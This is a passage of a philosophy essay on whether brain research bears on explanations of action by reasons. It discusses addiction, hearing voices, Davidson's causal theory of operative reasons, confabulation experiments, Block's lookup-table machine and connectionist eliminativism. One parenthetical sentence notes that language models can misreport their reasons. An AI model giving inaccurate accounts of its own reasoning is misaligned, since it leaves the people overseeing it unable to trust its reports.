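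Most addicted people respond to other considerations. Henden, Melberg and Røgeberg (2013), in *Addiction*, review evidence that money, fear of arrest and the wish to be a good parent affect how much people use. Surveys of the general population find that most addicted people stop by their mid-thirties, often without help. Experiments suggest that how much alcoholics drink depends more on how much alcohol they believe is in the glass than on how much is actually there. Some critics conclude that addiction is just a series of bad choices.

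That conclusion goes too far. The psychologist Gene Heyman, one of these critics, points to people who stay off drugs when they would otherwise lose their careers. But between 10 and 20 per cent of the people in the studies he relies on used drugs anyway, knowing they could lose their careers. The surveys are also hard to interpret, because many of the people in them were never severely addicted. Heilig, MacKillop and colleagues (2021), in *Addiction as a brain disease revised*, describe a study that asked people twice, five years apart, whether they had *ever* been dependent on alcohol. The answers should have matched, because someone who has once been dependent will always have been. They matched for 90 per cent of the women and 95 per cent of the men who came from treatment units, but for only about 30 per cent of the women and 65 per cent of the men in a sample from the general population.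 Some of the "recoveries" in population surveys are probably errors of diagnosis.

Henden and colleagues offer a way to accept both sets of facts by arguing that behaviour can be compulsive without coming from an irresistible desire. They support this with cases that psychiatrists already call compulsive. For example, someone who washes her hands for fear of contamination usually does it deliberately and with great care. In one form of therapy, she pats a dog and then waits a little longer each time before washing, until the urge weakens. She could not take part if she had no control over what she did, but that control is not easy for her. On this view, addiction makes it much harder, but not impossible, to choose anything other than the drug.

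They write that addictive behaviour is compulsive because it depends on a motivational mechanism that causes "dissociation in the addict's decision-making machinery". If they are right, two people could drink equally often, for what look like the same reasons, while only one drinks compulsively. This is closer to what Colombo needs than the prediction error is, since "compulsive" describes how a person acts. But the mechanism matters to their account because of its effect on the addict's choices. Any other process that made alternatives equally hard to choose would seem to make behaviour compulsive too, whether or not it involved dopamine.

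Research on the brain may also help us decide whether to believe what addicted people say about themselves. Many say that they want to stop, and sceptics reply that this is a convenient way to shift the blame. If wanting and liking depend on separate processes, and drugs strengthen only the wanting, then a person could sincerely say that she no longer enjoys drinking, thinks it a bad idea, and still feels drawn to it. We would then have less reason to say that she drinks because she really thinks it is worth it. Her friends might reach the same view after watching her pour bottles down the sink and buy new ones the next day, but the separation of wanting from liking makes it easier to see how she could be sincere about stopping and still buy more.

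### Is addiction a medical category?

A defender of autonomy may answer that none of this matters, because addiction is a medical category. Doctors redefined diabetes as they learned about insulin, and nobody took this to show anything about reasons. If addiction is a disease, discoveries about the brain can change what counts as addiction, but addiction never belonged to the space of reasons.

Heilig and colleagues trace the present meaning of "addiction" to the Roman Republic and note that the word originally meant enslavement. They say that scientists can define drug addiction as a state in which someone is unable to regulate her own use of a substance. A person regulates what she does, usually in the light of her reasons, and her brain does so only in an extended sense. The symptoms that psychiatrists look for are also mostly things a person does, such as using more than she intended,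 trying and failing to cut down, and neglecting work or family. DSM-5 requires at least two of eleven symptoms for a diagnosis, and a doctor can check for them without a brain scan.

So the reply fails as it stands. Addiction is a medical category, but to apply it a doctor has to understand what her patient intended, tried to do and cared about. This is also a problem for Colombo. Doctors today would diagnose addiction in a man who has every symptom on the list, even if a scan showed that his dopamine system responds normally. They would not diagnose it in a man who has the escalating signal but drinks one glass of wine a week and never thinks about it. The mechanism is therefore currently neither necessary nor sufficient for a diagnosis, and critics of the brain-disease view complain that nobody has found a brain signature specific to addiction. Heilig and colleagues defend that view and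 hope that researchers will one day define these conditions by more objective indicators, brain-based and otherwise. If doctors adopt such a definition, Colombo will have his example, but it will partly result from a decision about how best to group patients.

Jurjako argues more generally that the autonomy of the personal level cannot be upheld in psychiatry. One reason is that neuroscientists now routinely describe brain processes as carrying information, making inferences and even holding "beliefs", by which they mean states that encode probabilities. If brain disorders can involve errors of content as well as damaged tissue, one common reason for separating mental from brain disorders disappears. Jurjako cautions that a model's success does not show that two things are alike in every way. Engineers can use a model of flowing liquid to predict traffic, but traffic is not a liquid. He thinks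 the case is stronger for brains, because the mind's capacities depend on the brain and evolved with it. Even so, encoding a probability does not by itself make a brain state someone's reason for taking a drink.

The medical reply is still right that Colombo's example is about which people count as addicted, and that changing this classification can leave our explanations of their actions unchanged. To threaten the self-sufficiency of reasons explanations, he would need cases more like the accountant's, where learning the cause shows that her family was wrong about her reasons.

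### Why someone might hear his own thoughts as a voice

Addicted people usually have recognisable reasons for what they do. Hearing voices, one of the cases Shea discusses, begins with an experience that reasons don't explain. Suppose a man alone in his kitchen seems to hear someone say that the neighbours are watching him, and he draws the curtains. His belief that they are watching and his wish for privacy explain why he drew them. But no reason he could give would explain why he seemed to hear a voice when nobody had spoken.

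One possible explanation for hearing voices comes from the study of movement. When someone speaks aloud, the parts of her brain that control speech also send a signal to the parts that process sound. This signal, called a *corollary discharge*, predicts what she is about to hear, and her auditory cortex responds less to her own voice than it would to the same sounds from someone else. Many researchers think silent speech works in much the same way. If the prediction fails, something she says silently to herself could seem to come from outside.

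This would explain why the man's usual way of telling who is speaking no longer works. People don't normally need evidence that their silent speech is their own. Musholt makes a similar point about pain. When I say that I am in pain, I don't first have to identify who has it. The man in the kitchen has lost this kind of assurance and has to work out who spoke, as he would with a noise from the next room, and the words came to him as unexpectedly as another person's would.

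A faulty prediction of inner speech doesn't explain why the man goes on believing in the voice after he has checked that the room is empty. Some people who hear voices know that nobody is there. Shea supposes a fault in the capacity to respond to evidence, which would account for the belief as well as the experience. But the faulty prediction doesn't establish that the man has this fault too. Jurjako mentions studies that trace delusions instead to how patients' brains handle uncertainty when they revise beliefs. The man may have both that problem and the faulty prediction.

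*Corollary Discharge Dysfunction to Inner Speech* (Whitford, Chung and colleagues, 2025) is the best recent test of the inner-speech part. The study compared 55 patients with schizophrenia or a related disorder who were currently hearing voices, 44 patients who were not, and 43 healthy people. Participants watched a moving line on a screen and silently said "ba" or "bi" when it reached a mark. At the same moment, headphones played one of these syllables. In some blocks the participants only listened. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's response about a tenth of a second after each sound. This response is normally larger for louder sounds.

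In healthy people, the response was smaller when the silent syllable matched the one they heard, as if the brain had predicted the sound. In patients who were hearing voices, the response was larger when the syllables matched. This fits the theory well. Inattention is unlikely to explain the result, because patients who ignored the task would have had the same response in all conditions.

Other results fit less well. The researchers had expected patients without current voices to respond like healthy people, but these patients' response fell when the syllables did *not* match. Many of them had heard voices in the past, but their results did not clearly differ from those of patients who never had. The expected correlation between the abnormal response and the severity of the voices was weak (about 0.22), and an unpredicted effect was more closely related to severity. So the abnormality may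 have more to do with schizophrenia in general than with hearing voices, a possibility that Whitford and colleagues also raise.

Later studies have strengthened some parts of the case. One alternative explanation was that silently saying "ba" merely leads people to expect to hear "ba". Whitford, Godwin and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Mechanisms Underlying the Phenomenon of Inner Speaking-Induced Suppression*, showed 70 students a syllable on a screen and asked them to remember it, without telling them to say it silently. The brain's response was no smaller when the sound matched, so simply expecting a sound doesn't seem to be enough to reduce the response. Sonnelid, Boden and colleagues (2026), in *Corollary discharge dysfunction in auditory verbal hallucinations*, studied 14 patients and 15 healthy people as they spoke aloud. The difference between the groups was not statistically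 significant, but patients whose brains dampened the response to their own voice less had worse hallucinations. With only 14 patients, that result could easily change in a larger study, and several earlier studies found no such link.

There are also doubts about whether the theory explains the right thing. The Brains Blog's *Self-Monitoring and Auditory Verbal Hallucinations in Schizophrenia* points out that brains use corollary discharges for many purposes that involve no sense of self, such as keeping the world looking steady when we move our eyes. It also denies that patients in the central cases are hearing inner speech. Many patients hear a particular other person, with that person's pitch and accent, and a missing prediction would not by itself give a patient's silent speech another person's accent.

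*A review of functional and structural neuroimaging studies* lists an overexcitable auditory cortex and intrusive memories as alternatives to the inner-speech theory. *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* supports another theory, that people hallucinate because they rely too much on what they expect to hear and too little on the sound itself. This may be compatible with the inner-speech theory, since a brain that fails to predict its own speech might come to rely more on other expectations. On present evidence, faulty prediction of inner speech probably contributes to some people's voices but is unlikely to fully explain anyone's.

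The theory has not yet given doctors a new treatment or a test that predicts who will start to hear voices, though Whitford and colleagues hope for such a test. It could already change how other people understand the man in the kitchen. If the voice began with a failed prediction, his sister has less reason to look for a motive behind his hearing it, such as guilt that led him to invent accusing neighbours as a punishment. His worries may still explain why the voice talks about the neighbours, and her explanation of why he drew the curtains can stay the same.

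## Finding the reason a person really acted on

The accountant's family thought she gambled because she was lonely or in debt. When they heard about her drug, they had grounds to drop both explanations. People also misjudge each other's reasons in ordinary cases, because someone can have several good reasons for an action and act on only one of them. The reason a person actually acted on is her *operative reason*.

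Davidson made this central to the theory of action in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", a 1963 paper that opens his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). On his account, a reason for an action consists of a favourable attitude, such as a desire, towards actions of some kind, and a belief that this action is of that kind.

Suppose a man at a charity dinner writes a cheque to a children's hospital. He wants to help sick children and believes the money will help them. He also wants the other guests to admire him and believes they will if he gives. Each desire, with its matching belief, gives him a reason to write the cheque. But he may have acted on only one of these reasons. If we say he gave *because* he wanted to help, we are claiming more than that he wanted to help and that he gave.

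Many philosophers at the time thought that a reason explains an action by redescribing it as part of a familiar pattern, not by citing its cause. Davidson replied with an example from one of them, A. I. Melden. A driver raises his arm, and we explain this by saying that he is signalling. He is coming to a turn, knows he ought to signal, and knows how. But these three facts could also be true of a driver who raised his arm to wave to a friend. We can redescribe the movement as signalling only if we already know which reason he acted on. Davidson concluded that the reason a person acts on is the one that *causes* the action. He did not claim to have ruled out every rival account, and said that this was the best one "failing a satisfactory alternative".

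Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, thinks that opponents of the causal view have since found alternatives, and names Carl Ginet, George Wilson and Scott Sehon. Ginet proposes that as the donor writes the cheque, he intends by that very act to help the children, and that this intention determines which reason he acted on, whether or not it causes anything. But a man can sincerely intend to help even if he took out his chequebook only because he had an audience. Capraru defends the causal view in a different way, arguing that people often do what they have reason to do, which would be a staggering coincidence if their reasons had no influence on their actions. This is a good argument that reasons in general are causes, but it doesn't give us a way to find the cause of a particular gift.

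Davidson's argument may also prove less than he hoped. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* argues that to explain why someone acted on one reason rather than another, Davidson must add that some reasons are motivationally stronger than others, which his opponents can also say.

### When a reason causes the act in the wrong way

Davidson later found that an action can be caused by a reason without being done for that reason. In "Freedom to Act" (1973), he imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hold loosens. His desire and belief caused his hands to open, and would have justified letting go from his point of view, but he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*.

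The causal chain from a person's reasons to the result can also take an unplanned course outside the body. In an example that Davidson took from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. David Armstrong proposed that the events must roughly follow the agent's reasoning about how to get what he wants. The gunman planned to kill with a bullet, not a stampede, so Armstrong can deny that he killed his victim intentionally. Davidson was unsure whether this solved the problem, but he thought the difficulty raised by the climber's case was insurmountable. The climber may have reasoned only that loosening his hold would rid him of the weight, and events followed that reasoning. We could require that his reasons first make him want to loosen his hold, but that want could unnerve him too. Davidson kept the view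 that reasons are causes, but gave up hope of defining intentional action by its causes.

Bill Brewer (1995) says in *Mental causation: Compulsion by reason* that the climber's belief and desire loosened his grip, but the fact that they gave him a *reason* to let go played no causal part. Some other horrifying thought could have had the same effect on his hands.

This suggests a way to tell the cases apart. Suppose the man on the rope shouts that he will reach a ledge in ten seconds. A climber who was letting go on purpose could decide to wait, but if his hands were trembling, they would keep slipping even if he wanted to wait. When people act for a reason, their other beliefs and aims can usually still change what they are doing. An observer could notice the difference between the two cases without examining the climber's brain, although the way his brain was controlling his hands presumably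 explains it.

### Dennett's answer and the autonomist's

Dennett's 1969 answer refers directly to subpersonal events. In a passage from *Content and Consciousness* quoted in *Personal and Subpersonal Explanation*, he writes that "what makes a reason my real reason" is a fact about the information processing that caused the action. One of the events in that processing must have the content of the reason. On this view, the donor gave in order to help if the processing that led him to write the cheque included an event with the content that the money would help sick children. If it included only an event about what the guests would think, he gave in order to be admired.

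Dennett thinks a fact about parts of the donor settles a question about the whole person, namely why he gave. This is surprising, because Dennett also says in the same book that once we have explained someone's behaviour by their pain, we can explain it no further at the personal level. If Dennett is right, constitutive independence is false, because acting for a reason partly consists in having the right kind of event among the action's subpersonal causes.

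The climber is also a problem for Dennett. A thought about getting rid of the weight helped cause his hands to open, but it was not his reason for opening them, because he had none. Dennett could reply that the path from the thought to the trembling was not the relevant kind of information processing. But then he would need to say which kind is relevant, and "the kind involved in acting for a reason" would be circular.

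An autonomist can try to pick out the operative reason without mentioning anything inside the agent. The passenger in Hornsby's example would have taken a different bus if she had thought differently, and we can ask similar questions about the donor:

| Why he gave | If he thought nobody would know | If he thought the money would do no good |
|---|---|---|
| Only to help | He still gives | He keeps his money |
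| Only to be admired | He keeps his money | He still gives |
| For both reasons, neither being enough alone | He keeps his money | He keeps his money |
| For one or both reasons, either being enough alone | He still gives | He still gives |

His friends may know the answers from what he has done on other occasions, without a brain scan. But the answers are not always a reliable guide to his reason. Suppose he gave only to be admired. If he had thought nobody would know, he might have begun to feel proud of giving in secret, and given anyway. So what he would have done is good evidence of his reason, but there must be more to having acted on that reason.

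The bottom row is harder. If either reason would have been enough, removing one makes no difference, so the test can't show whether he acted on both or only one. Perhaps he gave to help the children, and his wish for admiration played no part, though it would have been enough if he hadn't cared about them. A hospital's backup generator is similar. The lights would stay on if either the mains or the generator failed, but on an ordinary evening only the mains is powering them. An electrician can find this out by checking which supply is running.

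In 1973, Davidson discussed a related puzzle about a man who chooses to do what outside forces would have made him do anyway. He answered that the man would not have done it *intentionally* without the choice, so something still depended on him. His answer doesn't solve the donor's case, because the donor would have given intentionally either way.

The autonomist can ask more detailed questions, such as whether the donor would have given less if nobody could see the amount, and whether he chose the fund that treats the most children or the one that puts donors' names on a wall. The answers would often show which reason moved him. But if every detail of what he did fits both reasons equally well, the autonomist must say either that there is no fact about which reason moved him or that the fact depends on something else.

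Brain research could in principle provide the missing evidence. Researchers might study the donor on occasions when only one of the reasons applied, and learn which brain activity goes with his concern for children and which with his wish for admiration. They might then find that only one of these contributed to his decision at the dinner. Davidson's argument against strict laws allows this, because on his view each of the donor's reasons is a physical event. If there is a fact about which reason the donor acted on, self-sufficiency fails in cases like this one. Such cases may be common, because people often have more reason than they need for what they do. An autonomist who denies that there is such a fact has to explain why the donor differs from the hospital lights.

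### Experiments on people who give the wrong reasons

Even an honest donor may not know why he gave, so asking him may not reveal the reason. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their responses. Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, quotes their account of their best-known studies, in which interviewers asked passers-by to pick the best-quality item of clothing. In one study, 378 people chose among four different nightgowns, and in the other, 52 people chose among four identical pairs of nylon stockings.

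People tended to choose items further to the right, and they chose the rightmost stockings almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when interviewers asked for their reasons, and virtually everybody denied that it could have had an effect when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices from general ideas about what makes a plausible cause. The knit or weave seems a more plausible cause of liking stockings than their place on a table. In 1978 they suggested that the effect might really be due to timing, with people preferring whichever item they saw last.

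Because the stockings were identical, no real difference in quality can explain anyone's choice. But the position effect is a fact about the group. If position had made no difference, about 13 of the 52 people would have chosen the rightmost pair. Suppose 20 chose it instead; we could not tell which of them would have chosen another pair if the order had been different.

Sandis accepts the results but thinks psychologists have misunderstood them. He distinguishes a person's *agential reason*, the consideration she acts on, from whatever explains why she took it to be a reason. BSE may explain why a cow died, but it is not the cow's reason for dying. Similarly, the position of the rightmost stockings may explain why a woman came to think they were smoother. Her reason for choosing them was still their supposed smoothness, so she identified her reason correctly even though she was wrong about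 the stockings.

Sandis gives a similar account of an experiment from the 1950s. Researchers gave housewives identical detergent in three differently coloured boxes to try for a few weeks. The women said that the detergent in the yellow box was too strong, that the one in the blue box often left clothes looking dirty, and that the third was wonderful. Sandis argues that the box affected which detergent they preferred *by* making them think one worked better. We could say that the reason they gave played no part in their preference only if the box would have had the same effect whatever they thought of the detergent.

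This account is plausible, but Sandis goes too far in saying that the evidence confirms it. The stocking study is compatible with two explanations. Position may have made the last pair feel smoother, so that the woman chose it for its smoothness. Or position may have led her to choose it, and she thought of smoothness only when the interviewer asked. She would give the same answer either way. An experimenter could start to distinguish these explanations by asking people to rate each pair's smoothness before they know they will have to choose, then checking whether position still affects the choice among pairs they rated equally smooth.

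*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article on the stocking study, also defends people's knowledge of their own minds. It argues that sceptics have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal, so the study doesn't show that introspection is untrustworthy.

Studies of *choice blindness* are harder for Sandis to explain. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials, the experimenter then handed them a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of these trials, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the photograph they had rejected. People noticed only about 13 per cent of the swaps at the time. In the rest, they gave reasons for a choice they had not made. One man said that he liked earrings, though the woman he had chosen wore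 none.

The man's liking for earrings can't be why he chose a woman without them. Sandis suggests that in such cases people may have had no agential reason, and made one up because they assumed they must have had one. That is plausible for some choices between faces. But the researchers also found that people explained swapped choices with similar detail and confidence to genuine ones. So a detailed and confident explanation is not good evidence that someone knows her reason. This doesn't show that people also invented their reasons for the genuine choices, since a true explanation can sound like an invented one.

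The most famous case involved P.S., a patient whose surgeon had cut the main bundle of fibres connecting the two halves of his brain, to treat his epilepsy. In 1978 Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described showing him two pictures at once. A chicken claw on the right side of his view reached his left hemisphere, which controlled his speech. A snowy scene on the left reached only his right hemisphere. He then pointed to related pictures, choosing a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. Asked why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

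Sandis rightly warns against drawing conclusions about everyday action from such patients. Most people's hemispheres share information, so they would have evidence about their choices that P.S. lacked. The case shows that someone can invent a reason fluently and without any sign of doubt, but it doesn't show how often healthy people do this.

How much did these studies depend on facts about the brain? The stocking and choice-blindness experiments used none. The researchers controlled what people saw, observed what they did, and compared this with what they said. Even with P.S., an experimenter could have changed the left-hand picture repeatedly and seen that the left hand's choices followed it. The anatomy explained why he couldn't report the snow, and gave the researchers a reason to think he was sincere and not joking. These experiments therefore support the claim that people can be wrong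 about their operative reasons, but they don't support Dennett's claim that subpersonal events are what make a reason the operative one. (Researchers have found that language models can misreport their reasons too.)

For the same reason, a defender of autonomy can accept most of this evidence. Sandis imagines an employer, Frank, who hires Arno over Maureen because he believes Arno types faster. Maureen is at least as fast, and Frank's belief comes from an unconscious bias against women. Sandis says that Arno's supposed speed really was Frank's reason. We could check this by showing Frank the results of a typing test. If he then offers Maureen the job, Sandis is probably right. If he comes up with a new reason to reject her, typing speed was probably never his reason. Either way, we can learn about his reasons without learning anything about his brain.

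### Whether hidden causes defeat agency

If people are often moved by things they would never offer as reasons, it may be unfair to praise or blame them for what they do. Doris (2018), in *Précis of Talking to Our Selves*, takes this worry seriously. His main example is evidence that candidates can gain several percentage points from being first on the ballot. Few voters would say they chose a candidate because the candidate's name was at the top. If the order of the names decides how someone votes, their judgement about the candidates seems to have played no part.

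Doris calls a cause of someone's behaviour a *defeater* if she would not recognise it as a reason for that behaviour even if she knew about it. He uses the idea to set out an argument for scepticism:

1. If a defeater is present, the person is not exercising morally responsible agency.
2. We are justified in treating an action as an exercise of such agency only if we can confidently rule out defeaters.
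3. For any particular action, we can't confidently rule them out.
4. So we are never justified in treating an action as an exercise of morally responsible agency.

Doris relies on two claims: that a defeater is a serious possibility in each case, and that it is morally wrong to blame someone who doesn't deserve it. He doesn't claim that defeaters are common, because nobody knows how common they are. He also doesn't count ordinary temptation as a defeater, because when he eats a doughnut against his better judgement, he still recognises its taste as a reason for eating it.

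The second step is open to question. As Doris acknowledges, ballot studies give results for whole electorates, and we can't use them to settle individual cases. A voter who has campaigned for a candidate for months would almost certainly have voted for her wherever her name appeared, so we can often be confident, though not certain, about a particular person. Doris rejects the sceptical conclusion for a different reason. He denies that responsible agency requires accurate self-awareness, and argues that people who know themselves poorly can still live by their values, helped by conversation with others.

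Levy (2018), in *Agency is realized by subpersonal mechanisms too*, objects to the definition of a defeater. He argues that what matters is what we *should* endorse, not what we would, and that the subpersonal mechanisms Doris worries about let us track and respond to reasons. For example, a diner may tend to order the first dish on a menu and deny that its position influenced her. If restaurants usually put their best dishes first, her tendency responds to a real sign of quality, and she ought to endorse it even if she wouldn't. The mechanism would then help her choose well rather than interfere with her choice.

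This reply works well when the hidden influence carries useful information. It works less well when officials order the names on a ballot by lot, because a name's position then gives no information about the candidate. Levy could still say that the mechanism is generally a good guide to reasons and has failed here, as eyesight sometimes does. But the voter would still not have based her vote on a good reason, and she would probably want to know that.

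Vanity is a problem for both tests. Suppose the donor gave only to be admired, but would sincerely deny that admiration is any reason to give to a hospital. By Doris's definition his vanity is a defeater, so he was not exercising responsible agency. Yet most people who learned this would hold him responsible for acting out of vanity, and might think a little less of him. Levy can't avoid this result by saying that the donor should have endorsed his vanity, because the donor should not have endorsed it. Levy would do better to apply the test to the mechanism as a whole, because people often learn how they ought to behave by noticing what others think of them, even if the donor learned only how to impress the guests that evening.

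## What kind of inner workings belief requires

When we asked why the donor gave, we assumed that he had beliefs and desires. Some philosophers think even this could be false if his inner workings were of the wrong kind. Colombo's route to constitutive relevance depends on research revising a concept such as addiction, but these philosophers argue for it on the grounds that our existing concept of belief already excludes certain mechanisms. If they are right, a creature could behave exactly like a believer without having any beliefs.

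### A table of replies and a Martian puppet

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues against a view that grew out of Alan Turing's test for machines. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Because judges can be gullible, Block improves the view on behalf of its supporters by defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. By "intelligence" he means the ability to think at all, not cleverness.

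Block then describes a machine that has this capacity. Only finitely many conversations are short enough to type in an hour. A huge team of programmers lists every one in which one party's remarks make sense, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. If a judge types "Do you like buses?", the machine finds every listed conversation that opens with those words, picks one at random and prints its second line, which might be "Only when it's raining." When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with these three lines, picks one and prints its fourth line.

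According to Block, this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". A programmer thought of every witty reply it gives. But Block thinks the machine is unintelligent because all it does is look things up, not because its replies are borrowed. The same machine would be just as stupid if it had come together by accident. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He doesn't require every thinker to work as we do. If Martians talked, traded and made films as well as we do, it would be chauvinism to deny that they think merely because their psychology works differently.

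By a rough estimate that Block considers, the list for conversations of a hundred sentences would have 1 followed by 1,500 zeros entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that an account of what intelligence is must also hold for machines that nobody could build. Dennett, commenting on an early version of the paper in 1978, proposed adding that an intelligent system must respond sensibly without letting its search grow explosively. Block answers that Dennett has conceded his point, because this is a condition on what happens inside the system. He also finds the condition unclear. Some version of his machine might meet it if a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, but human brains might not meet it if a system has to avoid the explosion altogether.

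In *Interpretivism*, Byrne discusses a similar case that Christopher Peacocke described in 1983. A computer on Mars controls a human body that has no brain. The computer contains a list of what a typical human would do in response to any stimulation after any history, so the body acts as a human would in all circumstances. Peacocke thinks the body has no beliefs or desires and is "just a Martian marionette".

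Two things are unusual about this body, and only one of them seems to matter. Suppose that the computer on Mars contained no list, and that the woman's own brain was there instead, connected to her body by radio. Most people would probably say that she still had beliefs. Conversely, Byrne suggests shrinking Peacocke's computer and putting it inside the skull, and doubts that this should change our opinion of the body's mental life. So if the puppet has no mind, the reason is the list and not the distance. (Byrne thinks it debatable whether Peacocke is right about the puppet at all.)

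If Block and Peacocke are right, constitutive independence is false in at least one respect, since how a creature produces its behaviour is part of what it is to have a mind. The requirement is negative, but it can still be constitutive, just as containing no meat is part of what makes a meal vegetarian. The argument doesn't show that any neuron is part of the woman's thought about the bus, because Martians with no neurons could have the same thought.

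McDowell could reply that a table fails to *enable* understanding, and that understanding is still a fact about the whole creature. But he would have to explain why a table that supports perfect behaviour doesn't enable understanding. The natural explanation is that thinking involves working things out from what one knows, which is partly a claim about how replies come about.

Explanations by reasons remain autonomous in other ways. "She thought it went to Westminster" can still be a complete answer to why the woman boarded, as long as she isn't a machine that runs on a lookup table. Discovering such a table inside a talkative stranger would change our minds about whether the stranger has beliefs, but it wouldn't change our concept of belief.

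### The argument from distributed storage

Few people expect to find a lookup table in anyone's head, but Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argue in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that a much more plausible discovery would show that nobody has beliefs. The view that there are no beliefs is a form of *eliminativism*. When a theory fails, scientists sometimes conclude that the things it described don't exist. They decided there was no caloric, the fluid once used to explain heat, when they came to explain heat by the motion of molecules. But Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, and nobody thinks Copernicus showed that Ptolemy's planets didn't exist. Which conclusion is right depends on whether the new theory contains anything similar enough to what the old one described, and Ramsey and colleagues admit that this is a judgement call.

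Ramsey and colleagues begin with three common-sense assumptions about beliefs, which they call *propositional modularity*. The first is that beliefs are separate from one another, so Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. The second is that what a belief is about explains its effects. People who think that snow in the mountains will delay the train, and then learn that there is snow there, usually conclude that the train will be late. The third is that a belief can be active on one occasion and idle on another. In one example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. When he infers that the butler is lying, he may be relying on either belief or on both.

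They then built a small neural network, Network A, that seems to store information without any such states. It consists of simple units that pass activity along connections, and each connection has a *weight*, a number that determines how strongly one unit affects the next. The network has 16 input units, 4 hidden units in the middle and 1 output unit. To present "Dogs have fur", they set the input units to 11000011 00001111, where the first eight digits stand for dogs and the last eight for fur. For "Cats have fur", they changed only the first eight digits. An output near 1 counts as "true" and an output near 0 as "false".

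They trained the network on ten true sentences and six false ones, such as "Fish have legs". Backpropagation, a standard procedure, adjusted the weights until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which it had not been trained on.

Each of Network A's answers depends on many weights, and each weight helps to determine many answers, so no single part of the network holds the information that dogs have fur. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it "simply makes no sense" to ask whether the stored information about dogs' fur played a role in a particular computation.

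They also trained Network B on the same sixteen sentences and one more, "Fish have eggs". The two networks differ in many weights, and no single difference encodes the information about fish eggs. If each network stored its sentences in separate places, B would just have one more entry than A. Both networks carry the information that dogs have fur, as would countless others trained on slightly different lists. But a scientist who described these networks by their units and weights would find no shared feature that could support a law. Common sense, by contrast, treats people who believe that dogs have fur as alike in a way that matters to psychology.

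Ramsey and colleagues argue that if human memory works like this, nothing in our heads is enough like a belief, and beliefs, like caloric, don't exist. They take no position on whether memory does work like this. They also assume that the network is a psychological theory. If it only described the hardware on which separate beliefs run, it would not conflict with the existence of beliefs.

They considered several ways to find beliefs in the network after all. "Dogs have fur" produces a distinctive pattern of activity in the four hidden units, 21, 75, 73 and 12 on their scale, so perhaps this pattern is the belief. They reply that beliefs last. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but a pattern exists only while the network is processing the sentence. Perhaps, then, the belief is the network's lasting *disposition* to produce the pattern, as sugar is disposed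 to dissolve even when it is dry. They answer that the dispositions in Network A all depend on the same weights, so one can't act while another stays idle, as Clouseau's beliefs can. They conceded that their argument would be in serious trouble if someone found a hidden code that kept the sentences functionally separate. (Researchers have since looked for where language models store particular facts.)

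The example is less damaging to common sense than it looks, because Network A doesn't draw inferences as Clouseau does. It labels one sentence at a time as true or false and never goes from two beliefs to a third, so it is no surprise that we can't say which beliefs it relied on along the way. A fair test would need a network that reaches conclusions in stages.

### Does common sense say anything about storage?

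Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, accepts that common sense is committed to something like propositional modularity, but denies that Network A conflicts with it. Ramsey and colleagues' argument for a conflict assumes that a representation can have its own effects only if it occupies a separate part of the network, and Egan points out that they never defend this assumption. But a telephone cable can carry many calls at once as a single varying signal. No stretch of the cable or moment of the signal belongs to just one call, yet equipment at the far end separates the calls and sends each to a different listener.

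Egan's example is the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which causes the disease although, according to Egan, its chemistry may not form a natural unit for a biochemist. The example is unfortunate, since biologists already knew that the disease comes from a change to a single chemical letter in a gene for haemoglobin, but the general point doesn't depend on it. *What Price Neurophilosophy?* makes a related point, that biologists did not have to abandon classical genetics when it failed to reduce to molecular genetics, and that the same would hold for our everyday psychology.

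Egan also denies that one kind of state must play every role of a belief. Connection weights might explain what a person believes while she is asleep, and patterns of activity might explain which of her beliefs she is using now. This suggests an answer to the problem about Clouseau. If his network produced the pattern for the missing train on its way to the conclusion, and never produced the one for the closed hotel, he relied on his belief about the train. Rival theories need a similar division anyway, because hardly anybody has a separate entry in memory for the fact that buses are bigger than teapots, though everybody believes it.

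More generally, Egan holds that beliefs, as common sense understands them, are inner causes with meanings, and that this understanding includes no view about what they are made of or how the brain stores them. By the age of six or seven, children can explain people's actions by their beliefs and desires, but there is no evidence that they have views about storage. Adults also largely agree about who believes what, even though they disagree about what a belief is or have never considered it. Bogdan (2015) also denies that common sense is committed to a particular design of the mind. He had argued earlier that common sense is a social practice of using and sharing information about other people rather than a theory of the mind, but he doesn't rest his denial on that view.

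This evidence is good but not decisive. A child can use the word "uncle" correctly for years before learning that an uncle has to be related to one of her parents. Similarly, our concept of belief might require something of our brains that we have never thought about. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, warn that "folk psychology", the usual name for the theory under attack, is ambiguous. It can mean either a theory implicit in what people say about minds or whatever in their heads lets them predict each other's behavior. Studies of children bear most directly on the second, while eliminativists mostly attack the first.

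### Davies: one concept, one inner state

In 1991, Martin Davies gave a different reason to think that believers must have a certain kind of inner organisation. His argument, which Egan quotes at length, starts from what it is to grasp a concept and builds on Gareth Evans's work.

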